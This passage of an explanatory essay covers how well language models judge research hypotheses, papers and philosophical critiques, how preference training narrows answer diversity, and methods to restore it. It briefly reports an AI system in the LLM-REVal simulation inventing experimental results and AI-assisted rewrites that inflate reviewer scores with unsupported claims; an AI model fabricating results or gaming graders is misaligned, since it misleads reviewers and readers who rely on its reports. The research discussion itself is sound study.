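It is hard to know how bad a 61% agreement rate is, because there is no record of how often a second expert would have agreed about the hypotheses' novelty. Each set generally went to a single author. If experts often disagree, even an excellent judge could not score much higher. Bao and colleagues calculated that two reviewers at the same conference also agree 61% of the time about which of two papers is better, but those reviewers were judging the overall quality of finished papers.

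Automatic measures of novelty performed about as well as guessing. They included the share of word sequences that didn't appear in the question and background, the distance in meaning from that material, and how low a probability a language model assigned to the text. Three leading general-purpose reward models did no better, scoring 47% to 51%.

Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, had more success with a measure of surprise, but they used it to identify the published hypothesis among 16 candidates for each of 1,323 papers. When asked to rank the candidates, GPT-5 put the published one first in 16.6% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. Nearly all of seven smaller models did better when the researchers instead measured how probable each model found the words of each candidate, given the background and the question, and chose the candidate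 with the highest average. This method was right 33% of the time, averaged over the seven models and two versions of the score. Because it favours whatever a model finds predictable, it may help to identify what scientists actually pursued, but it would tend to put a truly surprising hypothesis near the bottom.

Training on the scientists' ratings worked better than prompting. Bao and colleagues turned Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, into a reward model. Such training usually models the probability that a rater prefers hypothesis A to hypothesis B as 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the model's scores for the two, and adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices. Here it also pushed the scores further apart when the scientist's ratings were further apart. On pairs the model had not seen, the biology version agreed with scientists 69% of the time on novelty,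 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. The social science version reached 64%, 62% and 67%.

This reward model has learned to predict what the raters prefer. It has no information about which hypotheses are true, so if biologists tend to find unfamiliar ideas improbable, it will score them as improbable too. It gives separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability, so users can choose how to weigh them. But if a developer combines the scores as the scientists did, favouring probability over novelty, training an AI system to do well on the combined score would push it towards safe ideas.

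### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Ratings of an idea are guesses about how it will turn out. Two studies at Stanford University compared such guesses with later results.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 specialists in language technology to propose research projects on seven topics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and ranked the roughly 5% that were not duplicates. A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style to hide who had written them. The 79 specialists who reviewed the proposals rated the AI ideas more novel than the human ones, and perhaps slightly less feasible.

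The AI ranking was a weak point. Given pairs of conference papers, one accepted and one rejected, the model picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. But when one of the researchers chose the 49 best AI ideas by hand, only 17 of them were in the model's top 49.

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from the first study, 19 from humans and 24 from the AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Another 58 specialists reviewed the resulting papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the ideas' average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers carried them out.

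| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas before anyone tried them, but their scores then fell significantly more on all four measures. They ended up below the human ideas, though chance could explain the final differences if each idea counts once. Those differences are significant, except on novelty, only if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate piece of evidence, even though several reviews cover the same project.

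The AI ideas lost a full point for novelty even though their core methods hadn't changed. Perhaps the finished papers made similarities to existing work easier to see, or perhaps disappointing results lowered the reviewers' opinion of everything else. Either way, the first reviewers' novelty scores can't have measured only how new the methods were.

Scores given before the work generally predicted scores given after it only weakly. The AI ideas that had excited reviewers most beforehand tended to excite them less afterwards. With only 24 AI ideas, this correlation is uncertain, but it is a reason to be cautious about crediting an unusual answer because a few graders love it. The reviewers were too generous to proposals that looked novel, which is the opposite of what critics of grant panels complain about.

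The projects were small and all concerned ways of prompting language models. The final scores were still reviewers' opinions, although those reviewers had seen experimental results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also more than two years old, and a current model's ideas may do much better. But the weak link between first impressions and results reflects the reviewers' difficulty in predicting which ideas would work, which a better model wouldn't necessarily fix.

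### AI reviewers of finished papers

A finished paper gives a judge more information than an idea does. Several large AI conferences now allow or provide some AI assistance with reviews. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research which found that AI-written reviews focus on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews do.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that AI reviewers agree with one another too much. They generated AI reviews for 60 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews, and measured how similar the reviews of each paper were in wording and content. The average similarity was 0.88 for AI reviews and 0.81 for human ones. AI reviewers also repeated themselves from paper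 to paper. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while no stock phrase appeared in the human reviews of even 1% of papers. The effect was much smaller among the reviews actually submitted to the conference, 21% of which a detector had labelled as fully AI-generated.

The scores followed the same pattern. AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores, so the usual remedy of averaging several graders would help little. By the formula for averaging given earlier, five such reviewers would have a combined reliability of 0.83, but their average would still have a correlation of only about 0.2 with human scores, because averaging doesn't remove errors that all five share. If one AI reviewer misjudges a sound but unusual paper, the other four probably will too.

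Baumann and colleagues also showed that authors can raise AI scores without doing more research. They gave GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 the text of a paper and its AI review, and asked for a rewrite, which cost about 25 cents a paper. The reviewers were the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scores rose by 0.45 points out of 10 on average. A clearer paper may deserve a slightly better score, but many of the changes were extra hedges and words of emphasis such as "robust", and some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. The rewritten papers also became more alike.

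Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested whether AI reviewers can pick out the best papers. They had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each review 300 papers submitted to the same conference: 100 rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 selected for talks. The conference selected fewer than 2% of submissions for talks. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none distinguished talks from posters. The median scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude were 4 for rejected papers and 6 for both accepted groups, and Gemini's were 6 and 8. Human reviewers' medians were 4 for rejected papers, 5.3 for posters and 6.5 for talks. No model gave any paper a 10, the score that the instructions reserved for papers the conference should highlight.

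The comparison favours the human reviewers because their scores helped decide which papers became talks. Each human figure is also an average over several people, whereas each model gave one score on a six-step scale. Conference committees may also be poor at identifying the very best work, much as leading medical journals rejected the papers that later became the most cited. The models' narrow range of scores is harder to explain away, because Bao and colleagues found a similar central-tendency bias in older models on a different task.

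Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, reached conclusions more favourable to AI reviewers. They had nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) review papers submitted to AI conferences between 2017 and 2023, and compared the scores with what later happened to the papers. The scores of the best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had a correlation of 0.21 with citations over five years, compared with 0.14 for human scores. The model was also marginally better than human reviewers at identifying papers that reached the top 1% by citations. Both correlations are weak, and the models may have recognised famous papers from their training data, because most of them came out some time after the papers were public. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez avoided this problem by choosing models whose training ended before the papers appeared.

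Akella and colleagues also report that AI scores tracked novelty better than human scores did, with weak positive correlations of about 0.04 to 0.10 for most models and −0.10 for people. This result is hard to interpret because they measured novelty from reference lists, as Teplitskiy and colleagues did, and on the standard version of that measure a low number means high novelty. If they used the raw numbers, the models gave higher scores to familiar combinations, while people gave higher scores to unusual ones. That would fit their other results, in which models gave higher scores to conventional papers and people gave them lower ones. AI scores also had a stronger negative correlation with disruption, the degree to which later researchers cite a paper in place of older work (−0.21 for gpt-oss-120b and −0.09 for people).

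The studies disagree partly because they compared different models with different standards.

| Study | AI reviewers | Papers | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akella and colleagues | Nine open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b | AI conferences, 2017–2023 | Human scores, citations, novelty and disruption |
| Baumann and colleagues | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ICLR 2026 | Human reviews and acceptance |
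| Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 | ICLR 2026 | Human scores, acceptance and selection for talks |

For example, Baumann and colleagues found that human scores predicted acceptance better than the scores in AI-generated reviews did. This seems to contradict the result on citations, but human scores are one of the main reasons papers get accepted, which gives them a much larger built-in advantage in predicting acceptance than in predicting citations. Both studies report a correlation of about 0.15 between AI and human scores.

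Some models score papers more generously than others. Akella and colleagues found that all nine models they tested gave papers much higher scores than human reviewers did. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models and found that Llama 3.3 70B scored ICLR papers above the human average, by 1.5 points in one year and 1.8 in another, whereas GPT-5.4 scored them about half a point below it. Instructions also affect the scores. When Akella and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b that only 5% of papers deserve 8 or more, and let it reason for longer, its average error fell from 1.9 points to 1.1. This corrected the general level of the scores, but they remained bunched together.

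*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about critical work. It simulated a conference with DeepSeek-R1 as the main reviewer. When an AI-written paper and a human one shared a topic, the AI-written paper scored higher in 66% of pairs and lower in 26%. Human judges did not share this preference, and the AI system that wrote the papers had made up its experimental results by predicting them. The AI reviewer also gave low scores to human papers that contained critical statements, for example about risk or fairness, even after several rounds of revision. Human judges considered those papers valuable. The simulation included only 100 human papers, and a paper about the risks of a technology doesn't necessarily disagree with most experts. But if the pattern holds more widely, an AI judge could mark down a dissenting paper for its critical tone, however good its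 argument.

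## Does training on human preferences make AI answers more alike?

A grader can credit sound dissent only if an AI system produces some, and AI systems tend to repeat themselves, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when Si and colleagues used it to generate research ideas. This is partly because of how developers train these systems. They start with a base model, which learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text and can continue a prompt in many different ways. They then turn it into a useful assistant through further training, called post-training, which usually narrows the range of answers the model gives. Researchers call this narrowing diversity loss, or mode collapse when it is severe. Training on human preferences is one cause, though not always the largest.

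### How a majority becomes near-unanimous

RLHF has three steps. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and say which they prefer.

Second, the developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted share of people who prefer A is *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*)). Bao and colleagues' reward model used the same formula for hypotheses. Rearranging the formula gives *a* − *b* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If 60% of people prefer A, A's score is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

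Third, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the top-scoring answer every time. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose that A and B are the only possible answers, that the starting model gives A with probability *s*, and that the trained model gives it with probability *x*. Training then looks for the *x* that maximises

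*xa* + (1 − *x*)*b* − β[*x* ln(*x*/*s*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *s*))].

At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives

*a* − *b* = β[ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) − ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))].

Replacing *a* − *b* with ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and removing the logarithms gives

*x*/(1 − *x*) = *s*/(1 − *s*) × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β).

The trained model's odds of giving A over B are its starting odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, 60% of raters prefer A and β is 0.1, the trained odds are 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A about 98% of the time.

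Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the same result in another form in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. In their Proposition 3.1, the trained probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times *p*^(1/β). Dividing A's probability by B's gives the formula above. They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1 in published work. The table shows how often the trained model would give the majority's answer if it started out equally likely to give either one.

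| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | Over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

Training does not reward the model for matching the proportions of raters who prefer each answer. If slightly more raters prefer A to B, A gets a slightly higher reward every time, and only the penalty for departing from the original model keeps B in use at all. With the penalty's weight (β) at 0.1 and 60% of raters preferring A, B would have to be 58 times as likely as A before training to be equally likely afterward.

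The proof assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model has learned the raters' shares exactly, and that training continues until the model reaches the best balance of reward and penalty. With more than two answers, the result also requires that one score per answer can explain all the raters' choices. This fails if, for example, most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Real reward models are trained on only a few judgments of any pair and have to generalise from other prompts, and developers may stop training well before the optimum. Training therefore pushes a model towards the 98%, but a real product may be some way short of it.

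Amplifying the majority preference is often useful. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used for some of their experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and other researchers attribute much of that to random error. If 60% of raters prefer the correct answer and the rest choose wrongly by mistake, a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time is better than one that gives it 60% of the time. But if the other 40% have a well-reasoned objection, the same amplification nearly eliminates it from the model's answers. The reward model treats both cases the same because it learns only how many people preferred each answer.

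### Raters prefer familiar text

If raters split evenly between two answers, the formula leaves the answers' relative odds unchanged. But raters may prefer a familiar answer to an unusual one of the same quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias. They base the idea on psychological research showing that people like what they have seen before and tend to believe text that is easy to read.

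They tested it on HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured typicality by how probable each answer's words were, on average, under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of a higher helpfulness rating. Moving from one standard deviation less typical to one standard deviation more typical raised the chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

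*Verbalized Sampling* also reports that, on four other preference datasets, five smaller base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't match these pairs for correctness, and in one dataset the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people.

RLHF can amplify a small bias toward typical answers into a large one. If raters give typicality a weight of α, training raises the model's odds between two equally good answers to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, starting odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. The study's estimates of α (0.57 and 0.65) can't be used directly in this formula, because they are based on the average probability per word and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The measured odds, which were between 1.42 and 1.47, can be used in the earlier formula. With β at 0.1,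 they would multiply the more typical answer's odds by roughly 33 to 47.

Some of this effect may come from raters reasonably preferring clear writing. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear prose is probably easier for a base model to predict. The measure also reflects wording more than opinion. A writer can defend an unpopular view in very predictable sentences, so the test doesn't show how heavily raters penalise dissent itself.

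### Measuring the loss

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts that invite different answers, such as a request for a riddle or a car recommendation. It collected ten answers to each prompt from each model and counted how many were different. Two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names doesn't count. A classifier made these decisions and matched human labels on 79 of 100 test pairs.

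GPT-4o averaged 2.9 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8. On the 100 prompts the researchers wrote, eight answers from people at a single institution were more varied than most models' answers. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. All these models are from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current systems.

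The benchmark's second score, utility, combines variety with quality. It assumes that after each answer, a user asks for another with probability 0.8. The first answer therefore has a weight of 1, the second 0.8, the third 0.64 and so on, and an answer that repeats an earlier one scores zero. The total is scaled so that ten different perfect answers score 10. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.2. If users never asked for a second answer, the score would depend entirely on the quality of the first, which is what most benchmarks measure.

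Models that gave more varied answers were often not more useful. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, was the most varied, with 6.7 different answers out of ten, but its utility was only 2.8 because many of its answers were poor. GPT-4o had a utility of 3.3 with fewer than half as many different answers.

### Which stage of training narrows the answers

Preference training is one part of post-training. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Many then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on preferences without a separate reward model and has the same optimum as RLHF. A final stage of reinforcement learning may reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

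In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked answer diversity across the training stages of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published a copy after each stage. The Think version reasons at length before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly. The RL-Zero version skips the first two stages. The researchers took 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

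| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of the variety in its answers before preference training. Its fine-tuning examples came from only two AI models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so it learned to imitate a narrow set of answers. Instruct learned from more sources and lost more variety than Think during preference training, perhaps because it had more left to lose. The comparison isn't clean, because Instruct was trained from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning and regained some variety from there. Some of Instruct's preference data also came from a GPT judge. The study is therefore better evidence about post-training in general than about human preferences.

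*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that diversity declined more steadily in the older OLMo 2, falling at every training stage. The preference stage reduced diversity in both models, but the size of its effect depends on the earlier stages.

A loss of variety in meaning is easy to miss because the wording can stay varied. On a creative writing task, the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) raises a similar concern about maths, where a model can word the same solution method in many ways. Several training methods meant to preserve diversity reward low-probability text or differences in word choice, and a model could get some of that reward by rephrasing.

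Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers separately on six tasks with checkable answers. On one programming test, reduced variety among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the loss, and almost all the rest came from removing wrong programs. Reduced variety among correct answers accounted for 57% to 64% of the loss in maths and 83% on a test of following detailed instructions. Nobody can make this calculation for legal arguments or philosophical essays, because they have no ground truth to separate lost errors from lost insights.

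Post-training also brought large gains. An AI judge preferred stories by the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety, but it solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

When a model's answers vary little, their agreement can be misleading. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around popular misconceptions, taking the most common of 16 answers made every model less accurate than taking one answer. The models seem to have given the misconception most often, so the vote selected it.

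### When models are too varied

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that post-trained models don't always give less varied answers than people do. They divided the average similarity between two of a model's answers by the average similarity between two people's answers. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people, and a ratio below 1 means its answers are more varied than theirs.

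On survey questions, three of the four models tested had ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the four ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's solutions were more varied than those of human programmers. Training the models on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. The models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

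This suggests a simple way to make a model's answers as varied as people's, but it is less helpful for producing sound dissent. A model trained to match lawyers' answers would depart from the consensus about as often as lawyers do, and it would also reproduce their mistakes.

### What prompting can recover

*Verbalized Sampling* describes a method of the same name that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The reasoning is that a model that keeps giving the most typical joke when asked for one can still produce a typical range of jokes when asked this way.

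In creative writing, asking for a list of answers with probabilities made them 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time, and it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Much of the gain came from asking for several answers at once. Diversity scores for poems averaged 11.4 for single requests, 18.3 for a list of five and 21.9 for a list with probabilities. For jokes, the scores were 30.0, 58.8 and 62.5. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little difference between the two kinds of list. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain list covered 92.8% of the possible answers and a list with probabilities covered 87.2%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

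The method takes more computing and sometimes produces worse answers. The average score an AI judge gave the poems hardly changed across all models, going from 61.9 to 61.0. But GPT-4.1's score fell from 68.6 to 63.7, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 61.1 to 56.5. A version that asked for more answers over several turns avoided the drop for both models.

These results seem to conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that prompting or other changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone. However, their main test of such changes was to stop the Think models from reasoning before answering, which sharply lowered accuracy on hard tasks and didn't restore variety. They didn't test requests for a list. A model may still be able to produce answers that it almost never gives by default.

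Strong one-sided training can damage that ability too. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used everyday dilemmas with two answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side. At first, the models could still choose the other side's answer when prompted to, but they did so less and less as training continued, including on topics the training had not covered.

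In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the view it had been told to take. After further training in matching answers to views, the Llama model followed instructions over 90% of the time, up from near zero, and mostly kept its trained preference. The training and test prompts had similar wording, which may explain some of the recovery. When the models wrote answers in their own words, they held on to the other view for longer.

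The experiment was deliberately more extreme than the training of commercial models, which learn from many kinds of examples at once. But it shows that a model's usual answer and its ability to argue another view can change separately, so a developer who cares about dissent needs to measure both.

### Training that keeps more variety

The most direct fix is to separate the KL penalty's two effects, which are keeping the model close to its starting point and keeping its answers spread out. Slocum and colleagues gave each effect its own setting. In their version, the exponent on the raters' odds depends only on the setting for spread. Doubling that setting from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce the majority's share in the 60% example from 98% to 88%, and raising it to 1 would restore the raters' 60%.

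They tested this on models with 7 billion parameters. At the same quality, the answers were generally more varied than those from the usual method, raising the temperature. A higher temperature makes each word choice more random and soon produces gibberish. Quality still fell when they increased the spread too much, and the best results came well short of matching the raters' shares.

The more varied model was less accurate on maths problems when it had a single attempt. On the hardest school problems, it did 10% better than the standard model with 128 attempts, and it matched the standard model's 128-attempt result with only 84. The extra attempts were useful because the researchers could check which one was right, whereas a lawyer with 128 different memoranda would still have to work out which one was good.

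Ordinary preference training teaches a model to prefer the highest-scoring answer in a pool to the lowest-scoring one. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model to prefer the most unusual answer above a quality threshold to the most common of the poor answers. They applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B, which had named more than 10% of its invented characters Astrid. The characters' details became up to 45.6% more varied than with ordinary preference training, and story ideas up to 74.6% more varied, at similar quality.

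However, the tasks were very simple, and the stories were only lists of five keywords. For the stories, a reward model decided which answers were good enough to keep. If its raters undervalued dissent, a dissenting answer could fall below the threshold and never benefit from being unusual.

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue that a model's answers become less varied because training maximises average reward. The more often a model already gives an answer, the more training reinforces it. Their equation for this feedback shows that the more common of two equally good answers can become more common still. To correct this, they divide each answer's reward by how often the model currently gives that answer. On a small artificial task with four equally good regions, standard training settled on one, while their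 method found all four. In tests on generating hypotheses and molecules, they also report less collapse onto a few answers, with performance at least as good as standard training.

They call the collapse inevitable, which is too strong. Under their own equation, nothing changes if every answer earns the same reward, so the collapse requires some answers that earn less. A KL penalty also pulls equally good answers back towards their starting odds. RL-Zero, which Olmo's developers trained without a KL penalty, kept 93% of its diversity, so the collapse may be slow in practice.

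Dierking and colleagues propose a method that lets the developer choose how often each view should appear. It adjusts the balance between views without changing the choice of answers within each view. If ordinary training would produce a view 98% of the time and the target is 60%, a setting midway between the two gives about 90%. In preliminary tests with a small Llama model, the balance moved closer to the target on one cultural value, but the model still learned to favour one side on another value.

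This gives the developer direct control, but someone has to choose the target. A rule that a minority position should appear in 40% of answers would promote well-founded dissent and contrarian error equally. So would every other fix here, except where a separate quality check can distinguish the two.

### What a single answer leaves out

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues examined 67 benchmark papers from two AI conferences and found that over 90% graded only one answer per prompt. Grading one answer is a reasonable way to test what most users will see, but a poor way to test whether a model can produce a good unusual answer. In the 60% example, the trained model gives the minority's answer about 1.7% of the time, so a benchmark that takes one answer will nearly always miss it. Taking 16 answers would raise the chance of seeing it at least once to about 24%. If 80% of raters had opposed it, the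 model would give it about once in a million attempts, too rarely for more sampling to help.

Asking directly may work better in such cases, and it might also elicit the null hypotheses that models rarely proposed in Bao and colleagues' study. A low score could mean that a model can't dissent in this way or only that it doesn't do so unprompted, and these problems need different remedies.

Variety in a model's answers doesn't show that its dissent is sound. On questions about contested values, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model often contradicted itself across answers, and they couldn't tell whether it was expressing several coherent positions or was just confused. A model that picked a side at random and defended it badly could score well on many measures of diversity, while one that always gave the same answer would score badly on all of them, even if that answer went against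 the consensus for excellent reasons.

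## Can an argument be graded apart from its conclusion?

To credit a model that rejects the consensus for excellent reasons, a grader has to recognise excellent reasons without first deciding whether the answer is right. Philosophy is a good field for testing whether people can do this, because its experts disagree about many central questions. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 37% of respondents accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism. These theories roughly base morality on good character, duties and outcomes, respectively.

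Philosophers are also split on Newcomb's problem. A player can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A highly accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take that box alone, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. In the survey, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one. A grader who gave good marks only to essays that shared the grader's answer would give poor marks to essays defending a view that many philosophers hold.

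In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) propose grading arguments instead of conclusions. They claim that people agree more easily about how good a philosophical argument is than about which conclusion is true, especially when they can see what the argument is responding to.

Their example is utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. One critic objects that our moral reactions, for example to sacrificing one person to save five, don't depend only on consequences. Another objects that the theory has problems when the total is infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the first objection is more central but depends on intuition, and that the second is harder to dispute but less important. If the theory's defender has limited it to finite cases, the second objection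 hardly matters.

Cooper and colleagues support the thesis by observing that few big philosophical debates have ever been settled, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important. They add that textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is weak evidence, because two philosophers can agree that an argument is important and still disagree about whether it works. The dataset that Cooper and colleagues built provides a better test.

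### How LMCA scores a critique

The dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), pairs short texts that defend a position with critiques of them, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and the risks of AI. People wrote some of the critiques and language models wrote the others. The 2025 version had 951 rated critiques, and the August 2026 version has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1.

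| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
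| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

A critique's centrality is roughly the fraction by which a conclusion's probability would fall if the critique were correct. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either one would establish Z. The chance of Z is then 75%. If a critic showed that X was false, it would fall to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique of X alone has a centrality of about 1/3.

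Raters often can't tell whether a critique is central but weak or strong but peripheral. Suppose someone objects that approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, violates an important criterion, and it does violate the criterion, but the criterion isn't important. If the target is approval voting as a whole, the critique might score 1 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. If the target is only the claim that approval voting satisfies the criterion, it might score 0.1 for centrality and 1 for strength. The product is 0.1 either way, so Cooper and colleagues compare raters only on the product, which measures how far the critique refutes the whole position.

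Padding a critique also doesn't raise the product of centrality and strength. A critique that refutes a claim with a centrality of 0.5 has a strength of 1, so its product is 0.5. If the critic adds a failed attack on the rest of the position, centrality rises to 1, strength falls to 0.5, and the product stays the same.

Under the rubric, expert consensus doesn't count toward the strength score. A critique that cites most philosophers' rejection of dualism (the view that the mind is not physical) scores 0 for strength unless it also gives reasons against dualism. Confidence doesn't count either, so a critic who gives three reasons why a claim may be false gets the same strength score as one who gives the same reasons and declares it false. These rules are close to what a grader of dissent needs, since neither a view's unpopularity nor its author's confidence affects the score.

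### An "ought" from an "is"

The philosopher David Hume argued that facts about what is the case don't by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. One position in LMCA presents an argument about three characters from P. G. Wodehouse's novels as a counterexample. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to the position, both premises are purely descriptive, because the first is about what someone believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

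According to two of the critiques, the argument is valid but doesn't get an "ought" from an "is". According to one, the first premise already contains an "ought". According to the other, the second premise does, because it implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. Three people rated both critiques.

| | Blames the first premise | Blames the second premise |
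|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The first premise only reports a belief. Reporting Aunt Dahlia's moral belief is not making a moral claim, just as saying that Bertie believes the Earth is flat is not making a claim about the Earth's shape. But the second premise is that everything she believes is true, including her moral beliefs. The two critiques reach the same conclusion, so a grader who looked only at their conclusions would have given them the same mark.

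Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, fell for the weak critique and gave it 0.9 overall. Its explanation described the supposed flaw as a well-known fallacy, so it may have recognised a familiar complaint without checking whether the complaint applied. Cooper and colleagues measure the size of such a mistake by adding up the differences between the model's scores and a human's:

0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue,

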